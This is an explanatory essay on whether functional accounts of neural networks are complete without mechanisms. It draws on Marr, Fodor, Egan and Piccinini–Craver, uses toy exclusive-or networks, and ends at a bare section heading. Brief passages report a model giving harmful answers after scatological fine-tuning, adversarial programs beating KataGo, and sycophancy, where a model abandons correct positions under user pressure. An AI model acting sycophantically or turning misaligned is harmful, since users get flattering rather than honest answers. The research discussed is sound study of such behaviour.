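# Functional accounts and proposed mechanisms in explaining neural network behaviour

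## What a functional account says and what it leaves open

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many rounds until the network's outputs come close to the ones its designers want. The large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights, and the people who train them cannot tell why a model responds as it does just by reading its weights.

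We can explain a neural network by describing what it does, for example that it adds numbers, updates beliefs or plays a character. Such an explanation is implementation-neutral if it makes no claim about which internal parts carry out the function. A realisation is a particular arrangement of parts and operations that carries it out. Researchers disagree about how much an implementation-neutral account explains by itself, and about whether it should come with a candidate realisation, which could carry out the function but has not yet been shown to be the one in the network. Two networks small enough to check on paper illustrate the difficulty.

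### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its value is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a chapter from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the sum as z = w · x + b and the activation as a = f(z). A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

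Network A has two such units between input and output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2h2

Network B also has two, with different weights:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2

| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: h1, h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
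| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

The two networks give the same outputs on the four binary inputs, and "it computes exclusive-or" is true of both, but they compute it differently. Network A adds the inputs and subtracts twice the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Network B subtracts each input from the other and keeps the positive part. Their outputs differ at (2, 0), where A gives 0 and B gives 2. They also differ between the binary points: at (0.5, 0.5), A gives 1 and B gives 0.

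Exclusive-or is undefined at (2, 0), so the functional account was incomplete there, not wrong. It can be extended without describing a mechanism. "The output is the size of the difference between the inputs" describes B everywhere and mentions no units. The four binary cases don't determine which extension is right, so an observer has to try more inputs or look inside the network. Both are easy with networks this small, but a language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, and its internals take a great deal of work to interpret.

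Looking inside a network usually includes an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the network's internal state, made to see what happens to the output. If an experimenter holds h2 at 0, network A outputs the sum of its inputs, so it gives 2 on (1, 1) and is still correct on the other binary inputs. Network B is still correct on (1, 1) but wrongly gives 0 on (0, 1). The intervention therefore distinguishes two networks that, without it, give the same output on every binary input.

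### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and at the end the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The layers contain units like those described above, as well as attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to a later one. Each head's own weights determine which positions it draws on and what it carries over.

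Units and heads are the parts that designers build into a network. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often talk about features instead. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the word for neural representations that a person can interpret, such as a detector for edges in a picture or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. In Network A, the unit h2 is such a feature, since on binary inputs it is active only when both are 1. In large networks, single units seldom match single concepts this neatly. One unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread over many units. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour.

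Finding a feature does not show that the network uses it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) makes this point by comparison with neuroscience. Brain recordings show what information a region carries, but only interfering with the region shows whether behaviour depends on it. The standard way to interfere with a language model is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces the activations at one place in the network, commonly with activations recorded while the network processed other text, and observes how the output changes.

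### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for separating what a system does from how it does it comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines. He held that understanding an information-processing system requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why it computes that. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the system represents information and what steps it follows. The level of implementation concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

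Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, it performs addition. At the next level, it might represent prices as decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine; binary or Roman numerals would need other procedures. At the implementation level, it may be built from gears or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm, but the physical implementation is quite different.

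The "why" in the computational question is easy to overlook. Marr derived addition from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. He took these rules to define addition, but they do not quite do so. Combining prices digit by digit in binary with exclusive-or also satisfies all four, yet it would make two identical loaves cost nothing, so a shopper would want a further rule. Marr's argument is still of the right kind, because it explains the choice of function by the job a cash register has to do, without mentioning its gears.

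Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress this part of Marr's scheme and give a biological case. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, a network in the brainstem receives signals that encode how fast the eyes are moving and sends out signals that encode where they should point. The network integrates, rather than multiplying or factorising, because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity, and a network that computed something else would leave the eyes pointing the wrong way. This explanation relies on a fact about eyes, and Bechtel and Shagrir leave the question of how the brainstem cells perform the integration to the other two levels.

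Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. They argue that analysts have the most information at the computational level, because people wrote down the training objective, which is to predict the next token. At the algorithmic level they borrow from cognitive psychology, where researchers infer representations and processes from errors and similarity judgements. The implementation level covers the artificial neurons, the circuits and the methods for intervening on them. An example from He and colleagues shows how subject-verb agreement supports a claim at each level. A researcher may claim that the model completes sentences grammatically (computational), that it locates the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb (algorithmic), or that particular neurons encode the subject's number (implementation).

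The transfer is imperfect because an objective belongs to the training procedure, and the trained network may compute something else. Networks A and B would both score perfectly on a training set of the four binary cases, so the objective "compute exclusive-or" fits them equally well and does not determine their outputs for (2, 0). Bechtel and Shagrir draw a related distinction between Marr, who sought the function a system actually computes, and builders of Bayesian models of the mind, who describe the function a system ought to compute and assume that the actual function is close to it.

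Facts at the lower levels present the opposite difficulty, since they are complete but uninformative. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that without some interpretation of a trained network, an analyst can only name its lists of numbers as the "representations" and its whole run from input to output as the "algorithm". Both answers are true but unhelpful. The formulas for Network A specify every step it takes, yet most readers learn more from the sentence "it adds the inputs and takes off twice whatever exceeds 1".

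The word "implementation" also has more than one meaning. In Marr's cash register example, it meant gears or transistors. Ku and colleagues use it for weights and units, which are software and run unchanged on many kinds of chip. An earlier version of Marr's scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had four levels, including one for the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm and another for the hardware in which those mechanisms exist. Nearly every dispute about explaining neural networks is about the mechanisms rather than the hardware.

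### Multiple realisability

Multiple realisability is the thesis that different internal arrangements can carry out the same function. For example, gears and transistors can both add, and Networks A and B can both compute exclusive-or on binary inputs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the thesis famous, using pain as his example.

*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) argues against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Putnam pointed out that a defender of this theory has to find one such state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in, since octopuses are molluscs and surely feel pain. Creatures that can't feel pain must also be incapable of being in that state. Putnam granted that evolution might have produced the same state repeatedly, much as it produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals. But the theory covers every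 psychological state, so a single one that octopuses and mammals share with different physical correlates would refute it. He suggested hunger, and thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. He described an organism by a table that gives, for each internal state and combination of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of the motor outputs. The table describes each state only by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states. Someone who knows which state the organism is in can therefore predict much of its behaviour but learns nothing about its chemistry.

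A and B agree only on a sample of inputs, which is weaker than agreeing on every input. Agreement on every input is easy to produce: doubling the weights leading into one of B's hidden units and halving the weight leading out of it leaves B's output unchanged. Few people would call the result a different mechanism, though, and the bare thesis does not settle how different two arrangements must be to count as two realisations.

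### Grades of neutrality

Putnam's table specifies internal states but leaves their chemistry open. "Implementation-neutral" can therefore mean more than one thing, and writers who use the phrase do not always make clear how much they are leaving open. An account may leave open the hardware, the location in the network, the algorithm, or even whether its terms refer to internal states. The two small networks provide an example of each degree of neutrality.

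| The account leaves open | Example | True of |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | The unit h2 is active only when both inputs are 1 | A |
| Hardware and location | The network adds the inputs and takes off twice whatever exceeds 1 | A |
| Hardware, location and algorithm | Beyond the input, the network still distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1) | B |
| All of these, and names no internal state | The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1 | A and B |

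All four examples concern the binary inputs, on which the two networks behave identically, but only the last example is true of both. An account that doesn't specify a location or an algorithm can still be false of a network whose behaviour it fits, if it includes a literal claim about the network's internal state.

Claims about language models come in the same grades. Ku and colleagues cite the finding that "induction heads" implement in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed that occurrence. The claim leaves only the hardware unspecified. It identifies the components responsible, and a researcher can test it by patching or disabling them.

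Ku and colleagues also describe work on musical pitch, which led to a claim that leaves location open as well. Experimenters asked GPT-3, a model trained on text alone, to rate how similar pairs of tones are. The ratings fell as the interval between the tones grew, then rose again at the octave, as human ratings do. Multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together in space, arranged the tones in a helix with one turn per octave. Ku and colleagues treat the helix as evidence about how the model represents pitch. Their claim specifies a form of representation but not the layer or head where it occurs. The evidence is indirect, because a model could in principle produce such ratings from what people have written about octaves, without any helix in its activations.

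Saying that a language model performs Bayesian inference also leaves its algorithm unspecified. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible hypotheses, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Griffiths and colleagues, in a study that Ku and colleagues summarise, used a simple Bayesian model of prediction to recover GPT-4's implicit priors about how long or how large various things tend to be. This account doesn't specify the steps by which GPT-4 combines a prior with evidence, and the prior may not be something GPT-4 literally has. Ku and colleagues allow that a Bayesian model can be useful for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, in which case the prior may be no more than a compact summary of the system's answers. The probabilities that GPT-4 states for logically related events systematically violate the identities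 of probability theory, which is evidence against a literal reading. The claim that a model performs Bayesian inference can therefore belong to different grades, depending on what its author means by "prior".

The "embers of autoregression" account, due to McCoy and colleagues, starts from the training objective. A system trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report the tests. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. When it decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for probable sentences and 13% for improbable strings of words. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages should not be assumed to hold for current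 models. The account relates training to performance, led to a prediction that could have failed, and refers only to texts and scores, without naming any internal state.

The grades are not strictly ordered. In the example from He and colleagues, the claim that certain neurons encode the subject's number specifies a location but not an algorithm. From here on, "implementation-neutral" describes any account that does not specify a location, whether or not it names an algorithm or an internal state.

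### Three positions

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret Marr's computational level, and Bechtel and Shagrir list the main interpretations. Two of these resemble later positions in the debate about neural networks.

On one view, a functional account explains a network's behaviour if it correctly specifies what the network computes, and preferably why, whatever mechanism implements the computation. Egan similarly treats the computational level as an explanatory formal theory in its own right. On another view, the account is incomplete until someone finds the mechanism. Piccinini and Craver accordingly call such descriptions "elliptical or incomplete mechanistic explanations". On a third view, it is best to present the account with one candidate mechanism, marked as provisional, so that readers can see how a network might do what the account describes without mistaking the candidate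 for a discovery.

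## The case for a functional account that stands alone

Long before language models existed, philosophers argued that explanations can do without mechanisms. The best-known argument is in Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), which takes its main example from economics.

### Fodor on monetary exchange

Fodor used "special sciences" to mean all the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics, psychology and geology. He argued against reductionism, the view that the laws of these sciences are laws of physics stated in different terms.

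Suppose economists find a law that events of kind S1 cause events of kind S2. Reducing this law to physics would require a physical kind P1 that covers exactly the S1 events, a physical kind P2 that covers exactly the S2 events, and a physical law that P1 events cause P2 events. Philosophers call the statements that match economic kinds with physical ones bridge laws.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good. He agreed that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But people can pay by handing over a string of shell beads, handing over a dollar bill or signing a cheque, and these events share no physical property that distinguishes them from all other events. A physical description of all monetary exchanges would be a long list of dissimilar events joined by "or".

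Fodor denied that such a list could serve as P1. Laws relate kinds, and joining two kinds with "or" does not usually produce a third. For example, it is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but it does not count as a further law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate production or heat. Gresham's law therefore has no counterpart in physics, even though physics covers every event that falls under Gresham's law. An economist can discover what monetary exchanges have in common without asking what the money is made of.

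Mechanisms are still useful on this view. Laws outside basic physics have exceptions, and Fodor thought the physical details of a case show how events come to follow a law and why they sometimes fail to.

The argument also applies to the two small exclusive-or networks. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is true of both, while a statement about weights that covered both would have to list each network's weights separately. The argument helps less when the question concerns a single language model, because there is only one set of weights to describe. It also does not show that any particular functional account is true.

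### Kim's comparison with jade

Jaegwon Kim used multiple realisability to argue against Fodor. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) he compared pain with jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but differ in structure. If a geologist tests many pieces of jade and finds that they share some property, but all of them happen to be jadeite, the tests give no reason to expect that property in nephrite. They therefore do not support a law about jade.

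Kim held that a pain has effects only through the physical state that realises it. If those states differ as much between humans and octopuses as Putnam and Fodor supposed, then human and octopus pains have different causal powers, and a discovery about one is no guide to the other. Psychology would split into separate sciences for humans, octopuses and other species. By the same reasoning, "language models that play characters" might be no more a single kind than jade, which is two different minerals, and each model would need its own theory.

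Fodor replied in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997) that psychology does seem to have generalisations that hold across physically different systems, though he admitted he could not say why such systems should behave alike. David Papineau, in *Can Any Sciences Be Special?* (2010), looked for the reason in selection. If some process keeps the systems that have a certain effect and discards the rest, the remaining systems will share that effect whatever they are made of.

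Training is a process of this sort. Someone who has seen ten networks learn exclusive-or can expect an eleventh to give the right answers on the four binary cases, but has much less reason to expect the networks to agree at (2, 0), because no step of training depended on the output there. They may still agree if they share an architecture or a training procedure that favours one way of extending the function to new inputs, but this would have to be shown separately. Selection therefore resolves Kim's objection for the behaviour that training selected, though the objection still applies to behaviour on inputs unlike the training data.

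### Egan on the integrator

Fodor's argument concerns laws, whereas most work on networks is meant to explain a particular system's capacity to do something. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues that a mathematical function can explain such a capacity even when nobody knows the mechanism. The theorist identifies a function that mathematicians already understand, such as integration or vector subtraction, then uses facts about the environment to show why computing that function amounts to exercising the capacity.

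One of her examples is Shimon Ullman's theory of how people see the shape of a moving object. Given three views of four points that do not lie in one plane, only one rigid arrangement fits, and the visual system computes it. This works because most objects in our world are rigid. The theory therefore explains the visual system's failures as well as its successes, although very little is known about the neurons involved.

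Egan's fullest example is the brainstem integrator that Bechtel and Shagrir also discuss. People can hold their eyes at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store the position after the signal to move has gone. In Sebastian Seung's model, the network keeps a running total, adding velocity pulses for movement in one direction and subtracting them for movement in the other. Only the state of the whole network encodes this total, not the state of any single unit or group of units within it.

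David Kaplan proposed that a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to components of the mechanism. Eye position is a variable in the integration, but it doesn't correspond to any component, since a network is not a component of itself. Yet describing the network as an integrator makes sense of many inputs and outputs, and predicts the response to sequences of pulses that no experimenter has tried.

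Lawrence Shapiro's *Multiple Realizations* (2000) poses a dilemma for this defence of functional kinds. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour remove corks in the same way, so they do not count as different realisations of a corkscrew. But if two systems perform a function in different ways, they will have little else in common, and any generalisation that covers both will be "numbingly dull", like the statement that people use mousetraps to catch mice.

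Egan answers that a pocket calculator and a brain almost certainly add in different ways, so they are distinct realisations. Yet knowing that both add lets someone specify what they will do over an enormous range of inputs, so what they share is not dull. A critic could reply that every adder adds by definition, but the mathematics also has less obvious consequences. If the input to an integrator contains a small constant error, its output drifts at a steady rate, and if the stored total leaks away, the output returns towards its resting value. An engineer can apply both facts to a circuit of amplifiers, and a neurologist can apply them to a patient whose eyes drift back to centre, without either knowing anything about the other's system.

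Colin Klein made a related complaint in *An Ideal Solution to Disputes about Multiply Realized Kinds* (2008). Steel and glass can both be brittle, but almost nothing that metallurgists know about brittle steel applies to brittle glass. Egan grants that facts about a calculator's circuits will not apply to brains, but her explanation relies on the function that the two share, not on those facts.

One objection is that an equation can fit a system that computes nothing, as Kepler's laws fit the planets. Egan replies that a function-theoretic account requires more than a fit. For example, a system adds only if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that going into the state for n and then the state for m always causes it to go into the state for n + m. The mapping has to exist, even if the theorist does not know it. Such an account is therefore less neutral about what happens inside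 the system than a summary of its behaviour is. The integrator was also discovered partly from inside the animal, since Seung drew on physiological studies of the brainstem and the integrator's inputs and outputs are themselves internal signals.

Egan also argues that the function supplies a standard of correctness, which a description of the mechanism cannot. If a drunk person's hand overshoots a cup, a neural description covers what the neurons did, but we can call the overshoot a miscalculation only if we assume that the motor system's job is to subtract one position from another. Similarly, when unit h2 in Network A is held at 0, the network outputs 2 on (1, 1), which is an error if it is computing exclusive-or but correct if it is computing addition.

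She claims that the functional account explains something before the mechanism is known, and that its power to explain does not come from a promise to fill in the parts later. She accepts that a full account of cognition also needs the mechanism, and that knowing the mechanism makes the functional account more likely to be true.

### Chirimuuta on divisive normalisation

Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a stronger claim in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (2014). She argues that for some computations the missing biological detail would not improve the explanation at all. Canonical neural computations are operations that recur across brain areas and species, and her main example is divisive normalisation. Each neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the pooled input of a group of neurons:

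R_j = γ · D_j^n / (σ^n + Σ_k D_k^n)

Here R_j is the response of neuron j, and D_j is the input that drives it. The sum runs over all neurons in the pool, including j. The constant γ sets the maximum response, and n sets how steeply the response rises. If only neuron j receives input, it reaches half its maximum when D_j equals σ.

Suppose the pool contains two visual neurons, the first driven by vertical stripes and the second by horizontal ones, and let γ = 1, σ = 10 and n = 2. The first neuron then responds as follows.

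| Stimulus | D_1 | D_2 | R_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint vertical stripes | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Strong vertical stripes | 50 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Strong vertical and horizontal stripes | 50 | 50 | 0.49 |
| The same pattern at double the strength | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

The response levels off as the vertical stripes get stronger. It falls by about half when horizontal stripes appear, even though these do not drive the first neuron. It hardly changes when the whole pattern doubles in strength. Physiologists have recorded levelling off and suppression of this kind in the visual cortex.

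The formula doesn't specify how neurons carry out the division. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger reviewed the evidence in *Normalization as a Canonical Neural Computation* (2012), from the fruit fly's sense of smell to the monkey's visual cortex, and thought it unlikely that one biophysical mechanism accounts for all the cases. Attention heads in language models use a similar formula. The softmax function divides the exponential of each of a head's scores by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the proportions in which the head draws on different tokens. Programmers wrote that division into the model, and it has nothing physical in common with the division in the fly's neurons.

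Chirimuuta explains normalisation by its role in coding information. A neuron has a limited firing rate, but the strength of natural stimuli varies over a huge range. Neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of an image also tend to be active together, which makes their signals partly redundant. Dividing each neuron's response by the pooled activity keeps responses within range and removes some of this redundancy. The theorist can then say what would change if things were different. Without the division, for example, many strong stimuli would push the neuron to its maximum firing rate and become indistinguishable. This answer refers to coding, and describing the synapses would not improve it.

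An obvious objection is that the usefulness of normalisation does not explain why neurons do it. They might normalise for some other reason, with the benefit as a side effect, so the explanation also needs evidence that evolution or learning favoured normalisation because of that benefit. The recurrence of normalisation in unrelated circuits is some evidence of this. Even so, a physiologist who asks how horizontal stripes reduce a particular cell's firing will still have to find the cells or synapses responsible. Chirimuuta accepts that mechanistic explanations exist alongside her computational one, and denies only that computational explanations are unfinished mechanistic ones.

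### AlphaGo and the security of saying less

A LessWrong commenter made a version of the argument for language models in response to *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a post of August 2025. The post described a small GPT model that occasionally gave harmful answers after being fine-tuned on 200 harmless but scatological ones. The commenter had explained such results by the personas that a model can adopt, and another reader asked what this added to a mechanistic explanation. The commenter replied that they trusted the high-level picture more than any conjecture about its implementation, and drew a comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The claim that AlphaGo is good at Go is more secure than any hypothesis about how it picks its moves, because it would remain true even if a paper on the program's internals turned out to be wrong.

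The comparison is right about AlphaGo. A claim is at least as probable as the same claim with a mechanism added, and there is public evidence for the functional claim about AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016. The claim also names no internal state, so it is as neutral as an account can be.

It is much less clear that the comparison supports the persona account. "AlphaGo is good at Go" summarises results, whereas the persona account is a hypothesis about what produces them, a mixture of characters whose proportions change with fine-tuning. A score cannot settle whether that hypothesis is correct. The commenter had already noticed how easily explanations at this level come to mind. Another participant had suggested that the harmful answers appear because the original training text contained too little of the behaviour that developers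 want from chatbots. The commenter suggested that they appear because the text contained so much of it, and remarked that both of them found their own hypothesis plausible.

Even a well-supported summary of behaviour may have limits that it does not state. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained to play against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They won more than 97% of their games against it, although human amateurs could beat them. "KataGo is good at Go" was true of its games against ordinary opponents but gave no reason to expect these losses. Further play revealed the weakness without an account of KataGo's mechanism, so the case supports wider testing as much as it supports studying the network's internals.

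### A claim about strategic behaviour

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers an account that is meant to hold even if any one of its proposed mechanisms turns out to be wrong. Behavioural economists often describe a person's choice in a game as the classical solution plus a correction, which Teo writes as y_human = y_strategic + δ. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Classical theory predicts that the second player will accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the sum. Teo proposes that language models produce y_strategic alone in well-known games, because the worked solutions are in their training text.

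In people, the correction might come from loss aversion, anchoring, social comparison or something nobody has catalogued, and Teo's claim does not depend on which. But Teo is committed to a claim about the algorithm language models use, which is that they retrieve and recombine solutions instead of working them out under human limits. This leaves open which layers and heads are involved, but evidence that a model derives the answer from the payoffs of a familiar game would count against it.

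Some of the tests Teo proposes need no access to activations. One is to reword the same game in at least five ways, since retrieval should be sensitive to wording and the human correction should not be. Another is to use games whose solutions are absent from the major public training datasets. Teo reports no new experiments.

Some existing results count against the claim, whatever the mechanism. In a study by Brookins and DeBacker, which Teo's own survey includes, GPT-3.5 departed further from classical theory than humans did in two games. It cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, against 37% for humans, although classical theory recommends defection. It also split money more fairly than people do in the dictator game, where the classical solution is to keep everything. The claim does better in beauty contests, where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess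 and language models come closer to the theoretical solution than people. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and Kitadai and colleagues found that play in the ultimatum game moved towards theory as models became better at reasoning, so newer models may fit the claim better. For the older ones, the claim fails because an account that leaves the mechanism open depends entirely on behaviour, and their behaviour does not fit it.

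### An effective theory of a language model

Physicists can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure, without tracking its molecules. They call a theory effective when it describes a limited domain using a few large-scale variables like these. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, try to find such variables for language models. The variables should leave out most microscopic detail, predict their own next values, and be useful in practice.

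They write the second condition in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much some quantities reveal about another. If x_t is the detailed state of the model at token t and z_t is the macrostate, the small set of variables that summarises it, then

I(z_{t+1}; z_t, x_t) ≈ I(z_{t+1}; z_t)

Once z_t is known, in other words, the detailed state should add almost nothing about z_{t+1}.

In their main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on mathematics problems and recorded its activations at one middle layer, which has 2,880 numbers per token. They trained a small network to compress the activations for all tokens so far into a macrostate of 128 numbers, and a second network to predict the next macrostate from the current one. They repeated the procedure on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, and on a set of short stories. Across the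 four combinations of model and text, the current macrostate accounted for 91% to 98% of the variance in the next one. The best alternative in each setting, such as the raw activations or a standard compression of them, accounted for 57% to 79%.

The comparison somewhat favours the macrostates, because each representation was tested on how well it predicted itself, and only the macrostates were trained to do that. But smoothness alone does not explain the result, since another method, trained to find features that change slowly from token to token, did no better than the standard compression.

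When Ustaomeroglu and Qu grouped similar macrostates, the groups looked like phases of reasoning, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking candidate answers. To test this, they had one language model describe the course of the reasoning from the full text and another describe it from the sequence of groups alone. Other models rated how well the two descriptions matched, giving an average of 5.74 out of 10, compared with 4.86 and 3.52 for two sets of features from other methods. A score of 5.74 is modest, and anyone could write the full-text description by reading the response.

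Prediction and control are harder to get from the text. A sycophantic model gives up a correct or defensible position under pressure from the user. The researchers tried to predict this behaviour from the first 5–10% of a response by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The original macrostates did better than chance, but they beat all the alternatives only after retraining with labelled examples of sycophancy. Variables that predict themselves well are evidently not the best for every purpose. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare this with physics, where fluid flow and elasticity require different descriptions of the same matter.

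To control GPT-OSS-20B, they altered its activations, pushing its macrostate towards a chosen cluster. When asked to add the integers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one by one. When pushed towards a cluster they had labelled "known formula retrieval", it used n(n+1)/2 instead. For the integers from 1 to 61, it used the formula without being pushed, and no push made it add them one by one. In a larger test on 33 prompts, steering towards a cluster associated with resolving ambiguities produced the expected behaviour on 30. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a standard tool for decomposing activations, did so on 20.

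The encoder is itself a transformer layer with considerable capacity, so it might compute macrostates that the language model never uses. Steering changed the model's behaviour, which makes this less likely, at least for the clusters tested.

These results are good evidence that a description can omit heads, units and circuits and still support prediction and control. They are weaker evidence for an account that stands alone, because every macrostate is by definition a function of activations at a particular layer (the eleventh in GPT-OSS-20B), so the theory still specifies a location even though it leaves the circuit open. The theory is also less general than Fodor's example. "Monetary exchange" covers both beads and cheques, whereas each language model needs its own encoder and its own 128 variables. The statement that applies across models is that they set up a problem, manipulate symbols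 and check the result. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could not have worked out where to intervene from that statement alone.

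## The case that an account is incomplete without its mechanism

In *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue that functional accounts like Egan's are mechanism sketches, not a separate kind of explanation. A sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill in the missing pieces.

### Functional analyses as sketches

The philosopher Robert Cummins described functional analysis as explaining a complex capacity by dividing it into simpler ones. An example is the three-step account by He and colleagues of how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The account doesn't mention neurons, but on Piccinini and Craver's view it still restricts what the neurons can be like. If the model determines the subject's number before it picks a verb, something inside the model must differ between singular and plural subjects,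 and that difference must affect the verb. If nothing inside the model fits this description, the analysis is false, even if the model's sentences are grammatical.

The same kind of restriction applies to the exclusive-or networks. An account might say that a network detects when both inputs are 1 and then cancels its output. Network A could do the detecting with h2, which on binary inputs is active only on (1, 1). The account is false of Network B, even though it names no unit, because both of B's hidden units are 0 on (0, 0) as well as on (1, 1), so nothing after the input distinguishes the two cases.

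Piccinini and Craver conclude that an analysis that leaves out the parts is unfinished. Critics such as Daniel Weiskopf and Lawrence Shapiro reply that this doesn't follow. They accept that every activity needs some object to carry it out, but argue that a description of the activity can omit the object, and often should if the function is multiply realisable.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, accepts much of this criticism and defends a narrower version of the argument. In her version, two explanations belong to the same kind if they describe the same kind of dependence. Whether a functional analysis and a mechanistic explanation do so depends on the question they answer. Her distinctions come from psychology but also apply to language models.

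| Type of question | Example | What an answer has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Why do language models make verbs agree with their subjects? | What the models have in common, which may not include their parts |
| Contrastive | Why did this model write "are" rather than "is"? | The difference that mattered, such as a plural subject |
| Non-contrastive | Why did this model produce exactly this output? | Everything that made a difference, including the parts |

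Rumana concedes that a functional answer can be enough for generic and contrastive questions. Her contrastive example, taken from Shapiro, is an experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it was on the list. People took longer when the list was longer, but the extra time per digit was about the same whether the answer was yes or no. If they had stopped at the first match, they would have needed 3.5 comparisons on average to find a digit in a list of six, and six to establish that it was absent. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before answering. This explains, without mentioning neurons, why "yes" is no faster than "no".

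An answer like Sternberg's can be complete and still be wrong. James Townsend pointed out in the 1970s that people who compared the digit with every digit on the list at once would show the same response times if the comparisons slowed down as the list grew. Psychologists therefore need other evidence to tell which process people use, and some of it may have to come from the brain.

Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver are right when the question is non-contrastive and about a single event. If an explanation must include everything that made a difference, there is no reason to include the activities and omit the parts. She accepts that scientists with limited resources can't meet this standard, but thinks it is the right one for classifying explanations. But most questions about language models are generic or contrastive, and for these her version of the argument doesn't show that a functional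 answer is incomplete.

She also describes a way to resist the narrower argument. A functional analysis in psychology usually explains how people do a task correctly, and what counts as correct may not depend on the mechanism. In Sternberg's experiment, the marks on the paper stood for numbers, and his instructions made one of two levers the correct one to pull. Neither fact was part of the mechanism in the participants' heads. To explain their success, a psychologist has to match steps in the task with steps in the participant, but a description of the mechanism covers only the steps in the participant. Similarly, the rules of English make "are" the right verb after "the keys to the cabinet", whatever a particular network does.

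Rumana's conclusion is conditional. If a task is simply what a mechanism does, or what natural selection shaped it to do, then the task adds nothing to the mechanism and the narrower argument stands. She also acknowledges that her alternative leaves a gap, because psychologists describe the matching steps with words such as "encoding" and "representing" but seldom say what these consist of. A mechanist could reply that such words are placeholders for missing parts.

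### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

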